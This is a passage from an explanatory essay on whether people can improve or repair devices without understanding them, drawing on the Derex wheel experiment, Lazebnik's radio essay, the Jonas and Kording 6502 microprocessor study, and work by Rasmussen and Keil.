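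The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster. Each weight of mass m at distance r from the axle adds mr² to it, so moving a weight from the innermost position, 6.5 cm from the axle, to the outermost, about 37 cm away, multiplies its contribution by 33. Weights close to the axle therefore make a faster wheel. Moving the top and right-hand weights farther out than the others shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start, but it also increases the moment of inertia, so the best design is a compromise.

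After five attempts, each participant saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Five pairs tested understanding of the moment of inertia and five tested understanding of the centre of mass. Random guessing would get an average of 3.3 right.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour (a descent of about 29 seconds) for the first people in the chains to 145.7 (about 25 seconds) for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. The average score on the test was 4.60 for the first participants and 4.47 for the fifth, so the later participants understood the wheels no better.

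Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and 6 received one that covered both. The other 18 received theories that mentioned neither.

Many of the incomplete theories were correct in what they covered, but they narrowed what people tried. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Compared with people without a theory, they did better on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. The limited range of wheels may explain this, because people without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass.

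### Whether the wheel needed some understanding

The experiment shows that a device can improve without its makers understanding it any better, but not that they need no understanding at all. Participants scored above chance from the start, and their designs were far from random. Many of their wheels had the centre of mass near the axle or above and to the right of it, where it helps the wheel to start. Derex and colleagues accept that such intuitions made the search faster. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, praised the experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but said that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random".

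A stronger objection came from François Osiurak and colleagues, who think technical reasoning drives much of this kind of progress. In their 2021 partial replication, *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, understanding did increase as the device improved. The 2019 result therefore doesn't always hold, but better understanding may not have caused the improvement, because a person who inherits a good design also has a better example to learn from.

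The two results may also be closer than they seem. In the 2019 study, the 95% interval for the change in test scores ran from a loss of 0.34 points per generation to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of a whole point over the four steps from the first person to the fifth would fit the data. A study with only 14 chains and a ten-question test could easily miss an increase of that size.

The task also suited trial and error because almost every attempt produced a speed, so participants could tell whether a small change had helped. In some repairs, people have no such feedback to guide them.

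### A radio with nothing visibly wrong

In his 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to mend a broken transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical working radios, take them apart, and classify the components by shape and colour. Then they would remove components one at a time to see what happened.

One researcher would find that the radio falls silent without a certain long metal rod, the FM antenna, and would name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that don't need the rod but do need a piece of graphite, the AM antenna. The two researchers would argue until somebody found the switch between AM and FM. Every result in the story is correct, but none explains how a radio turns a broadcast into sound.

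Lazebnik conceded that these biologists could repair some radios. A burnt-out component would look different from the same component in a working radio, so they could replace it. He thought they would almost certainly fail if several adjustable components were out of tune, because such components look normal and have the right connections. An engineer could fix the radio with a circuit diagram, which shows in a standard, quantitative language what each part should do. Lazebnik argued that biology needs a similar formal language.

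A diagram can greatly reduce the number of trials a repair takes. Suppose a radio has eight adjustable components with ten settings each, and plays only if all eight are right. There are 10⁸ combinations, and trying one a second could take about three years. Unlike the wheel, the radio gives no sign when seven of the eight are correct. But if a diagram shows where to measure each component's effect separately, a technician can set them one at a time, in at most 80 trials.

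The essay is a thought experiment compatible with what Rasmussen found. His technicians' routines also depended on knowing where signals go and what the readings should be. A technician can use this information without being able to derive it, but someone with only a pile of dismantled radios doesn't have it. The repair may therefore depend on a formal account even if the repairer doesn't understand it.

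### A microprocessor whose workings are known

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording turned Lazebnik's question into an experiment in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether the methods' findings were correct. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

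One method imitated studies of brain damage. The researchers disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling nearly half of them made no difference, and disabling about as many stopped all three games. Others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". They seem specific to one game only because the other two happened not to use them.

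Other methods had similar results. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although they had no special role in vision. Statistical summaries of the whole chip's activity picked up real signals, including its clock, but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, but they argue that a method that works on brains ought to reveal something useful about a much simpler system.

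This is good evidence that a set of correct experimental results can fail to explain the mechanism, but weaker evidence about repair. If no game starts, any of more than 1,500 transistors could be the cause, so the symptom hardly narrows the search. But a repairer would replace the whole chip, which doesn't require understanding its transistors. An engineer correcting a flaw in the chip's design would need that understanding, because every replacement would have the same flaw.

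### What people have instead of a theory

People who lack a theory can still test things by hand. Rasmussen's records show technicians doing so, and Derex and colleagues found that participants' wheels got faster over a series of attempts. Neither study compared people who could test with people who couldn't, so neither measured how much testing helped. Handling the wheel didn't give most participants a complete theory of it. The software agents described earlier can also compensate for a missing theory by running tests.

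People may also notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. Rasmussen proposed that a subconscious model continually predicts what the surroundings will do, and that a wrong prediction triggers conscious thought. An operator could then rely on routines most of the time and reason only when the routines stop working. The power-station recordings fit this idea, since operators mentioned detailed readings mainly when a task was unfamiliar. But Rasmussen called his model tentative, and the recordings didn't measure surprise. The accidents that concerned him suggest that this trigger sometimes fails or comes too late.

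People can also ask someone who knows more. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describe adults as having a strong sense of who is likely to know what, which they use to find experts and to support their own incomplete understanding. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, says people also have rough expectations about how things work, which limit the explanations they make up on the spot. A car owner who can't explain an alternator may still know to ask a mechanic about a flat battery, not a plumber. These studies do not establish that this sense of who knows what helps people repair things, so that link is conjecture.

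The wheel experiment tested only a narrow form of learning from others. Participants inherited two arrangements, some with a short theory and some without. They used separate entrances and exits so that they couldn't meet, whereas a technician in a workshop could ask the previous person what else they had tried.
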